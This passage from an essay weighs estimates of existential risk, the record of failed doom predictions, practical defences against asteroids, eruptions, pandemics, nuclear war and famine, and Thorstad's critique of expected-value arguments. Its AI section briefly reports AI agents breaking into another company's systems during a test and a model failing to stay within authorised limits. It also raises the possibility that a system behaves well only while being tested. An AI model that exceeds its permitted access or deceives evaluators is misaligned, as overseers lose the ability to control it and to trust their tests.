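Experts also face pressure to understate risks. The researcher David Manheim interviewed infectious disease experts about the chance of a natural disease killing a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. When he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like, all but one accepted that it could. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war, openly chose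 his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Silence from most of a profession is therefore poor evidence that its members see no danger.

### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against these estimates in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government could justify using a probability in one of three ways. It could use the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. It could use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. Otherwise, it has to rely on personal judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers. They add that forecasters' records cannot show whether they are good at judging such rare events. They also argue that a democratic government that wants to restrict what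 people do should be able to give reasons those people can examine, and that a number based on somebody's intuition doesn't meet this standard.

Their argument is strong against any policy that depends on the risk being 10% rather than 1%. The 2023 study supports them, since weeks of careful discussion barely changed estimates that were 200 times apart. But their argument doesn't show that the risk is low. Unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high, and the superforecasters' estimates of AI progress were too low.

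*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in Breakthrough Journal, is less careful but makes one very good point, which is that people should examine how a catastrophe would come about and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. "P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The essay's two writers have long criticised apocalyptic claims about the environment.

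They apply this advice to RAND's study of extinction. RAND's researchers took seriously the possibility that an AI could secretly make huge quantities of greenhouse gas, but dismissed extinction through nuclear war partly because there are too few warheads. They point out that an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could presumably make more warheads too. RAND's conclusions therefore depend heavily on which of today's limits the researchers assumed would still apply.

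The essay also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both when a model obeys a harmful instruction and when it disobeys a harmless one. The complaint about loose language is reasonable, but it does not apply to the tournament, where forecasters only had to judge whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000, for whatever reason.

Advocates can reply that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Imagine a safety measure that would prevent one in ten AI catastrophes, and suppose that each catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars. These numbers are invented, and real measures are much harder to assess. If p is the chance of a catastrophe, the measure saves an expected p × 0.1 × 100 trillion dollars. A government that rejects it on grounds of cost acts as if p were below the break-even point:

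| Cost of the measure | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% |
| $500 billion | 5% |

The first measure is worthwhile whether the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% or the experts' 12% is closer to the truth, so a government could adopt it without deciding between the two. The second is worthwhile only if the experts' estimate is closer. Beard and colleagues also argue that research and spending have to be prioritised somehow, and that this requires numbers.

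The reply is correct, but it defends the use of probabilities in general more than any particular estimate. Someone who has to act on an implicit number may still not know what it should be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, as the billion-dollar measure does. An expensive or intrusive policy is much harder to justify, because the case for it may depend on a difference in probability that no available method can measure.

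### The record of failed predictions

People have been predicting the end of the world for millennia, and so far they have all been wrong. Critics argue that this should make everyone suspicious of the latest predictions. The famine forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s are a better test than religious prophecies, because educated people based them on real trends in population and food.

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock predicted mass starvation within a decade and recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by stating that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed millions of people rather than hundreds of millions.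 India roughly doubled its wheat harvest between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s, largely by planting new high-yielding varieties.

Ehrlich's warning cannot be defended, as failed warnings often are, on the grounds that it prompted the action that prevented the disaster, because he said that no programme could prevent it. He and the Paddocks also deserve little credit for the new wheat, which the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had begun developing in Mexico in the 1940s. Following the Paddocks' advice on food aid would have caused deaths that India managed to avoid.

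The defence works much better for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out, emissions fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Without evidence like this of a warning, an action and a measured effect, an advocate could count any disaster that doesn't happen as a success.

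Advocates also point out that the failure of every past prediction of extinction, like humanity's survival record, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would be left to look back on a prediction that came true. This argument does not apply to the famine forecasts, because billions of people would have survived to see them come true. Critics can therefore still cite the record of predicted disasters that would have left survivors, which shows that intelligent people can be confidently and badly wrong.

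AI forecasts have erred in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers expected machines to match human intelligence far sooner than they did, while the tournament's forecasters expected too little progress. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of disaster by a particular date, but a much weaker reason to distrust an estimate like Ord's. If his 1 in 6 risk is spread evenly over a century, any given decade has about a 98% chance of passing without an existential catastrophe, so even several decades without one would be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

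## Which risks can be reduced in practice

Someone could accept all of Ord's risk estimates and still doubt that spending money would reduce the risks. A problem's tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce it, which is separate from the problem's size. People can do a great deal about some tiny risks and nothing about some larger ones.

The benefit of working on a risk depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it that the work removes. Halving the risk from asteroids, which Ord puts at one in a million, would remove a 1 in 2 million chance of catastrophe. Cutting the risk from AI, which he puts at 10%, by one ten-thousandth of its value would remove 1 in 100,000, or 20 times as much. If the risk from AI is instead 0.05%, as Fodor estimates, the same proportional cut would remove only 1 in 20 million, and the asteroid work would remove ten times as much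 risk. Both comparisons assume that the AI work achieves its cut. Nobody has shown what share of the risk any such programme removes, and a bad one might add to it.

### Three places to stop a disaster

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

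Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 1%. Then p is 0.05%, and halving any one of the three lowers it to 0.025%. Cutting c from 10% to 5% therefore reduces p as much as cutting e from 1% to 0.5%, although the first cut is ten times larger in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should ask which of the three is easiest to halve. They think a large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheap improvements in each layer eventually run out.

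They also warn against spending on a layer that is almost certain to fail. The damage from a large asteroid would be global at once, so g is close to 100% and money would do more good if spent on deflection or emergency food. But the formula assumes that money can strengthen a layer, and critics who call the remedies impractical doubt that it can.

### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is the clearest success. Astronomers have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across, and engineers have changed the path of a smaller one.

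On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, each orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that each orbit became 33 minutes shorter, with an uncertainty of 1 minute. Two independent methods gave the same answer. The collision threw rock off the surface, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos much harder than the spacecraft did.

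The size of that recoil is still uncertain. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts the total push at 2.2 to 4.9 times the spacecraft's own momentum, depending on Dimorphos's density. A European probe, Hera, has since arrived to find out. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the impact flattened one whole face of Dimorphos and left it tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders now surround Dimorphos and its companion, Didymos. Engineers planning a real deflection would want to know in advance whether the target would react like this, especially if it might need a second impact.

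DART's success is also weak evidence that we could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity. Cheng and colleagues (2023) calculated that the collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A push along an asteroid's path around the Sun changes the time each orbit takes, so the asteroid drifts further from its original course with every orbit. After a time t, a change in speed of Δv moves the asteroid roughly 3 × Δv × t from where it would otherwise have been. At 2.7 millimetres per second, it would take about 25 years to move an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by the radius of the Earth.

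An asteroid 1 km across has nearly 300 times the mass, so the same collision would need about 7,000 years. A heavier, faster spacecraft would need less time, but for large asteroids engineers would probably have to use nuclear explosives, a method nobody has tried.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a useful test of the rest of the system. A telescope network found it in December 2024, and by mid-February 2025 astronomers gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the asteroid prompted the first formal threat notice from the international warning network. Astronomers ruled out a collision with the Earth later in February 2025. A year later, the James Webb Space Telescope tracked the asteroid from 450 million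 km away, which let astronomers rule out a remaining 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon.

The odds of an impact rose before they fell, which is normal. Early observations leave a long strip of space through which an asteroid might pass. As astronomers shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the strip no longer includes the Earth. The public therefore saw frightening odds that further observations were always likely to bring down to almost nothing.

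Astronomers detected the asteroid, but deflecting it might not have been possible. Experts told Scientific American that even eight years would have been too short to prepare a mission to push it away. For the possible lunar impact, the remaining options were to shatter the asteroid, vaporise it with a nuclear device or let it hit the Moon. It was 60 metres across, so it could have destroyed a city but was too small to destroy civilisation.

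Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* says there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across, and that astronomers have found fewer than half of them. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find more, including dark asteroids and those that appear close to the Sun in the sky. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, ahead of the June 2028 deadline in the agency's 1.2-billion-dollar plan. Congress first gave NASA the task in 2005, so the work has taken more than two decades even though the programme is popular and the hazard is well understood.

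Asteroid programmes now have little extinction risk left to remove. Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids is about 0.0006% of his total for existential risk, so even perfect protection would leave the total almost unchanged. The estimated risk fell mostly because surveys showed that the large asteroids were not on course to hit the Earth. The surveys did not change any asteroid's path, but if they had found one on a collision course, people would have had a chance to act.

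### Eruptions and hazards with no defence

Ord thinks supervolcanoes are 100 times more likely than asteroids to cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody can stop one from erupting. The best-known proposal for preventing an eruption, from Brian Wilcox of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and colleagues, is to drill up to 10 km down beside the magma under Yellowstone and pump water through the hot rock to carry heat away. The geothermal plant would cost about $3.5 billion and could earn money by generating electricity.

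By a rough calculation, freezing a trillion tonnes of magma, the minimum for a super-eruption, means removing about 3.5 × 10²⁰ joules. A plant that extracted 3 gigawatts of heat, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would need some 3,700 years, even if no new heat arrived from below. Wilcox himself expected the full job to take tens of thousands of years. Drilling in the wrong place might also crack the rock above the magma and help cause the eruption. Yellowstone is only one of about 20 such volcanoes.

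Preparing for an eruption is far more practical than preventing one. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at one in six. Such an eruption throws out at least 100 billion tonnes of material, a tenth of the minimum for a super-eruption. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people and ruined harvests as far away as Europe. Cassidy and Mani complained that governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on asteroids but have no comparable programme for large eruptions, which are hundreds of times more likely this century than asteroid and comet impacts.

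Researchers have recommended monitoring more volcanoes, since only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had even one instrument such as a seismometer nearby. They also called for better forecasts of how an eruption would affect food and trade, and for research on ways to counteract the cooling. Before Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, scientists monitoring the volcano persuaded the authorities to evacuate tens of thousands of people, which the US Geological Survey estimates saved at least 5,000 lives. This is good evidence that monitoring protects people who live near a volcano, but much weaker evidence that it would protect people on the other side of the world from a failed harvest.

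No defence exists against a nearby stellar explosion or vacuum decay. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets might one day help against dangers that affect the whole Earth, but vacuum decay would destroy those settlements too. The only reassurance is that it is unlikely, and nobody should spend money preparing for it, however bad it would be.

### Disease

The evidence that people can reduce the harm from disease is much stronger. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. In 2003 health workers had no vaccine for the first SARS virus, but they stopped it after about 8,100 cases by finding and isolating infected people. Regulators authorised Covid-19 vaccines within a year, and Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that these prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first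 year of use.

Health officials can act sooner if they detect an outbreak sooner. Italy's national health institute later tested stored sewage from Milan and Turin and found traces of the Covid-19 virus in samples from 18 December 2019, about two months before doctors identified the first locally infected patient. The test would have worked at the time, but nobody was running it. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage during routine checks. The health service offered children an extra vaccine dose, and nobody in Britain is known to have been paralysed.

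Polio was already on the list of things to look for. A programme meant to catch an engineered disease would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and detect anything unfamiliar, which costs more and produces more false alarms than testing for a known virus. Even a correct alarm is useful only if governments act on it.

Masks and respirators have an advantage against unknown diseases because their filters catch particles regardless of the genes they contain. The best trial of masks in daily life took place in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic and covered about 340,000 adults. Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Use rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but mask use rose only modestly and the masks were fairly simple.

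Good respirators could do much more. US safety regulators assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer breathes in by 90%. If each person with a new disease would normally infect three others, and a fraction f of people wear such respirators wherever they might catch it, each case infects 3 × (1 − 0.9f) others. With half of people protected, this number is 1.65 and the epidemic still grows. Once about three-quarters are protected, it falls below 1 and the epidemic shrinks.

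Few societies could get three-quarters of people to wear a tight respirator at work and at home. A stockpile could more realistically protect the people who run hospitals, power stations and food deliveries. That might keep essential services from collapsing even if the disease kept spreading, and such a collapse is the more plausible route from a pandemic to an existential catastrophe.

Preventing deliberate attacks is harder. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans such weapons almost everywhere. Its budget in 2020 was about 1.4 million dollars, which Ord points out is less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The comparison shows neglect, but not that more money would solve the problem. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union joined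 the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which a larger staff at the convention would not have stopped.

Many remedies for pandemics work, so the critics' objection fails for pandemics in general. Advocates still lack direct evidence that these remedies would stop a deliberate attempt to kill everyone, but an attacker who has to get past early detection, respirators and vaccines faces a much harder task.

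### Nuclear weapons

Governments have cut the world's stock of warheads by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, which shows that arms control is possible. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. An American programme begun in 1991 helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads in the former Soviet Union, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

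These cuts are easier to verify than their effect on the risk of war. The remaining weapons could still cause a global famine, and cutting warheads by four-fifths does not make war four-fifths less likely. A false alarm can start a war even if few missiles are ready to launch. Measures against accidents, such as telephone links between leaders and longer decision times, may matter more than further cuts, but their benefit is almost impossible to measure because nobody can know how many wars they have prevented.

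The political obstacle has grown. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and New START has since expired. Russia also invaded Ukraine after it had given up its nuclear weapons, which makes disarmament harder to argue for. Governments can plainly reduce nuclear risk when relations between them are good. Donors who fund research and campaigning have much less influence, and it is hard to tell how much of the progress since the 1980s came from campaigns rather than the end of the Cold War.

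### Food without sunlight

If a war, eruption or asteroid blocked the sun, most deaths would come from hunger. The simplest protection would be to store food. One year's supply for 8 billion people would take about 1.8 billion tonnes of grain, more than 60% of the world's annual cereal harvest. At 250 dollars a tonne, the grain would cost about 450 billion dollars, not including storage. Buying that much quickly would raise prices for people who already go hungry. One year's supply might also be too little, because the cold after a large war could last more than ten years.

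David Denkenberger, an engineer and co-founder of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, argues for preparing alternative ways to make food. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, he and Joshua Pearce proposed growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning wood into sugar, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that people or animals could eat. Research and pilot plants would cost a tiny fraction of what storing food would.

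Seaweed is one of the more promising options. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues, including Denkenberger, modelled how it would grow after a nuclear war and found that it would still grow in tropical seas. Production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months, limited mainly by how fast people could build the farms. The 45% includes animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains so much iodine that people can safely eat only a limited amount.

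Some of the other foods have been produced as well as modelled. A plant in Chongqing, designed to make 20,000 tonnes a year, feeds natural gas to bacteria and sells the resulting protein as fish feed. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, opened a factory in 2024 that can make about 160 tonnes of bacterial protein a year for human consumption, enough for about 7,000 people. The Chongqing plant could supply fewer than 800,000 people if its product were fit for them to eat. So the biology works, but production would have to grow thousands of times larger while governments were dealing with a catastrophe.

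These factories also need electricity, gas, spare parts and trade, which a nuclear war might destroy. Denkenberger's approach looks better after a distant eruption, which would dim the sun but leave most industry intact. After one of the smaller nuclear wars in Xia's study, existing food would be enough if countries shared it. A trade agreement might then save more people than a bacterial protein factory, provided frightened governments kept to it.

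New foods could help with other disasters too. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions possible pathogens that destroy food sources instead of infecting people. Food that does not depend on fields would help protect against them.

### Refuges

A refuge is a place where a group could live through a disaster that killed everyone outside. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, because a sudden disaster would leave no time to get inside.

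Nick Beckstead, another advocate, replied that such refuges would add little because submarine crews, existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide much of the same protection. A new refuge would help only in a disaster that killed all of these people, spared the refuge, and left a world its occupants could eventually survive in.

Islands have the best record of keeping out pandemics. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let a ship carrying infected passengers dock, about a fifth of the population died. The islands were otherwise very similar, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment. New Zealand's border closure in 2020 also kept its Covid-19 deaths very low until most people had been vaccinated.

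Submarines are a poorer substitute. They normally carry about three months of food, and most of the crew are men, so they would need to find other survivors soon. A crew could wait out a fast epidemic but not a decade of failed harvests. Purpose-built refuges would be more useful against something that persisted in soil and water, such as mirror bacteria, if engineers could keep the air, water and food free of contamination for decades. Beckstead's objection is strong for most known hazards, and helping islands plan how to close their borders and feed themselves would be cheaper.

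### The practical record on AI

The charge of impracticality matters most for AI, the largest risk on Ord's list. Critics complain that advocates predict extinction and then demand measures that are either too weak to help or impossible to enforce. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but none of the leading companies did so.

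Since then, companies have paused some work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. In September it announced a wider pause after another incident. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Tests can therefore change what a company releases, which sceptics had good reason to doubt in 2023.

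But the pauses followed break-ins or failed tests, and the company decided when they would end. They are evidence that one developer can stop for a few weeks, but not that all developers would stop for years. Competition also discourages pausing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its rivals.

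AI evaluations, like sky surveys for asteroids, can find a danger but not remove it. They are less reliable than sky surveys because an AI system might behave well only during a test, while an asteroid's path doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. AI also has no equivalent of DART. If an evaluation finds that a system far more capable than people is dangerous, nobody has shown how to make it safe except by not using it.

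American states have passed AI laws, but these mostly require disclosure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law limits how dangerous a model may be, but a company can be fined for breaking its published plan, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise.

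The national agreement is even weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Auditors might still uncover problems that a company would have missed or hidden, but it is too early to say whether they will. The accord also covers only six companies in one country.

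Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI to a few trusted groups. They expect such policies to fail as the knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, and to concentrate power in the meantime. They would rather strengthen likely targets such as software, laboratories and elections. This is sound advice against misuse by people, but it is less reassuring against an AI system that could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

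Advocates do have policies, and some of these policies have changed what companies do. But advocates cannot show that they have lowered the chance of extinction by any particular amount. Testing and disclosure could remove a good part of the danger if it comes mainly from careless deployment, but they may remove almost none if it comes from a system that deceives its testers.

### Whether general preparation is enough

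Advocates also answer the charge of impracticality by proposing to prepare for effects that many hazards share, which does not depend on any single hazard being tractable. Emergency food, for example, would help after a war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend reducing risk factors such as bad global governance and regional wars.

This is a good argument for measures that have been shown to work. It doesn't remove the need for evidence, because a food programme that fails after a war will probably fail after an eruption too. Food stores and refuges also help least with the largest risks on Ord's list, since a hostile AI, or people who wanted nobody to survive, could attack them. Nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids make up about 0.11 percentage points of his 17% total, so halving all three with emergency food would reduce it by less than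 0.06 points.

Preparation can also waste money or do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. The last person known to have died of smallpox caught it in 1978 in a building where scientists were studying the virus. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. AI evaluations can do harm too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking ability.

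These cases show that a measure against a very unlikely disaster has to be very safe itself. If a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the pandemic it studies, its work must reduce the risk from other sources by more than that. Sewage monitoring, respirators, volcano instruments and sky surveys easily meet this standard, but experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous may not. The cases are not a reason to avoid preparation altogether. A precaution that is never used isn't a waste, and asteroids are rare enough that misuse of deflection would take years and be easy to see.

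The table compares the main measures.

| Hazard | Available measure | Evidence that it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Sky surveys and deflection | 95% of those over 1 km found; DART shortened an orbit by 33 minutes | Deflection needs years of warning and is untested on large asteroids |
| Large eruptions | Monitoring, evacuation and food planning | Evacuation at Pinatubo saved at least 5,000 lives | Nobody can stop the eruption or the global cooling |
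| Nearby stellar explosion or vacuum decay | None | None | No known defence |
| Natural and engineered pandemics | Early detection, respirators, vaccines and border closures | Smallpox eradicated, SARS contained, American Samoa spared in 1918 | Governments may act late, and the weapons ban has no inspectors |
| Nuclear war | Arms treaties and protection against false alarms | Warheads cut by more than four-fifths, with inspections | The largest powers have no treaty limiting their arsenals |
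| Loss of sunlight | Continued trade, less animal feed, seaweed and bacterial protein | Models and small factories | Production would have to grow enormously during a crisis |
| Disasters that spare only isolated groups | Islands and refuges | Islands have kept out epidemics | Few are prepared to support themselves for years |
| AI | Evaluations, pauses, disclosure laws and audits | Tests have delayed or stopped releases | Competition, weak enforcement and no proven way to control a superintelligence |

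## What a reduction in risk is worth

Money spent on sky surveys or sewage monitoring could buy malaria nets instead. Advocates usually defend the spending by arguing that if extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives, even a tiny cut in its probability outweighs almost anything else a donor could do.

Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2013. He conservatively supposed that Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill reasoned similarly about the asteroid surveys of the 1980s and 1990s, and estimated an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with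 malaria nets at about $5,000, roughly 36,000 times as much.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (a version of which appeared in *Ethics* in 2024) that such calculations inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. He accepts for the sake of argument that a future with more happy lives is better, so his objections concern how long humanity will last and how many people there will be.

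### Surviving ten million centuries

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, here a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many centuries. If the period risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. At 20% a century, slightly above Ord's estimate, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting a hundred.

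Bostrom's billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad objects that a cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk sounds trivial but would require an enormous fall in the risk per century, kept up through centuries that nobody alive today can control. If this generation runs a one in ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

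Ord replied in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepting the arithmetic but denying that Bostrom had made a mistake. He argued that a programme to get humanity through this century doesn't also have to make later centuries safe, because something else might. He thought Bostrom needed only a small chance, say one in a million, that risk would fall far enough. He pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years.

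Ord is right about what the programme has to do, but a one-in-a-million chance of a safe future would lower Bostrom's expected number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁰. The same cut in risk would then be worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million. Ord guesses that the chance is much higher, and a safe future might contain many more lives than Bostrom's conservative estimate. But if risk stays at 20% a century forever, humanity can expect only about five centuries even if it survives this one, and the cut is worth just 50 lives.

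### How many people there would be

Bostrom's assumption of a billion people looks cautious, since far more than that are alive today. Thorstad objects that estimates like this one are based on how many people a planet could support, whereas demographers project how many are likely to be born. When he wrote, women worldwide had about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965. If the average stays below about 2, the population eventually shrinks.

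If a population keeps shrinking at a steady rate, the number of people still to be born is limited, however long the population lasts. If women average 1.66 children, each generation is about 83% as large as the one before, and all later generations together (0.83 + 0.83² + 0.83³ and so on) are only about five times the size of the present one. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears modelled this case in more detail and projected at most 20 to 30 billion future lives, compared with MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ for a long future on Earth. With 30 billion lives at stake, Bostrom's cut in risk would be worth 300 lives.

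Ord replied that the number of people a planet can support is a rough guide to its future population, but probably a better one than today's birth rates extended over millions of years. He added that including scenarios of permanent decline would barely change the average. He is right about the average, because a 90% chance of 30 billion lives and a 10% chance of 10¹⁶ give an expected 10¹⁵. Thorstad has evidence against a quick recovery in births. Birth rates are falling even among the groups with the largest families, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not raised them. This evidence is useful for predicting births over the next century or two, but very weak for the year 10,000.

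Assumptions about population growth affect the estimated value of preventing extinction even if humanity settles other planets. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a future in which settlers spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a million dollars does more good preventing extinction than improving global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumed that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next, five light years away. Under that assumption, preventing extinction does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15% a century.

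### What a biosecurity programme buys

Background risk is the existential risk from all sources other than the one being reduced. Preventing a pandemic adds less to humanity's expected future if a war or an AI system is likely to destroy humanity soon anyway.

Thorstad shows the effect with a cost estimate from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 study of biological risk. They imagined a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its value. If this risk, b, is 2% per century, the highest of their estimates, the programme lowers it by 0.0002. They assumed a population of 10 billion for a million years, which is 10¹⁶ life-years, so the programme saves 0.0002 × 10¹⁶, or 2 trillion, life-years at 12.5 cents each.

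This treats the whole million years as guaranteed once humanity avoids the biological catastrophe. Thorstad includes the chance of surviving each century. If the total risk is r per century, humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the first, (1 − r)² of surviving the first two, and so on. Each century holds 10¹² life-years, so the expected future is:

10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] ≈ 10¹² × (1 − r)/r

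At a total risk of 20%, this comes to 4 centuries' worth of life instead of 10,000. The programme lowers the total risk from r to r − 0.01b. Subtracting the old expected future from the new one gives the gain:

10¹² × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)]

With b at 0.02 and r at 0.2, the programme gains about 5 billion life-years at $50 each. Even this assumes that it lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers only this century's risk, the gain is 10¹² × 0.01b/r, or a billion life-years at $250 each, which is 2,000 times the original cost. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, so the programme beats them only if it lowers risk permanently.

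The result also depends on the estimate of biological risk, which is disputed. Another of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods gives a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to both figures.

| Biological risk per century | Total risk per century | Cost per life-year, permanent cut | Cost per life-year, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | $50 | $250 |
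| 0.01% | 20% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | $25 | $2,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 25 cents | $250 |

The first and last rows give the same cost for cutting risk in this century alone, although the risks in the last row are 200 times lower. In this model, that cost depends only on biology's share of the total risk, which is a tenth in both rows.

### How pessimism weakens the case

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that pessimism is a poor way to make the case for reducing existential risk, although people often assume it is a good one (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it*, 2023). In the paper's simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same total risk, r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v, whatever r is. Halving a risk of 20% prevents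 ten times as much danger as halving a risk of 2%, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long.

A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth more when risk is low. Removing a tenth of a percentage point adds 50% of a century's value if the total risk is 0.2%, but only 0.5% of a century's value if it is 20%. This advantage of low risk grows if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century at a risk of 20%, and nearly 50,000 times at 0.2%.

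This is a problem for critics as well as advocates. If all the risks are ten times smaller than Ord thinks, a given proportional cut is worth no less, because humanity's expected future is about ten times longer. To argue against working on a risk because it is low, a critic would need to show that the other risks remain large, or that the same proportional cut gets harder to achieve as risk falls. The second is plausible, since people usually take the easiest precautions first. Ord says he had already made the main point in *The Precipice*, where he observed that people who think the risk is low typically use this as an argument against working on it.

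### The time of perils

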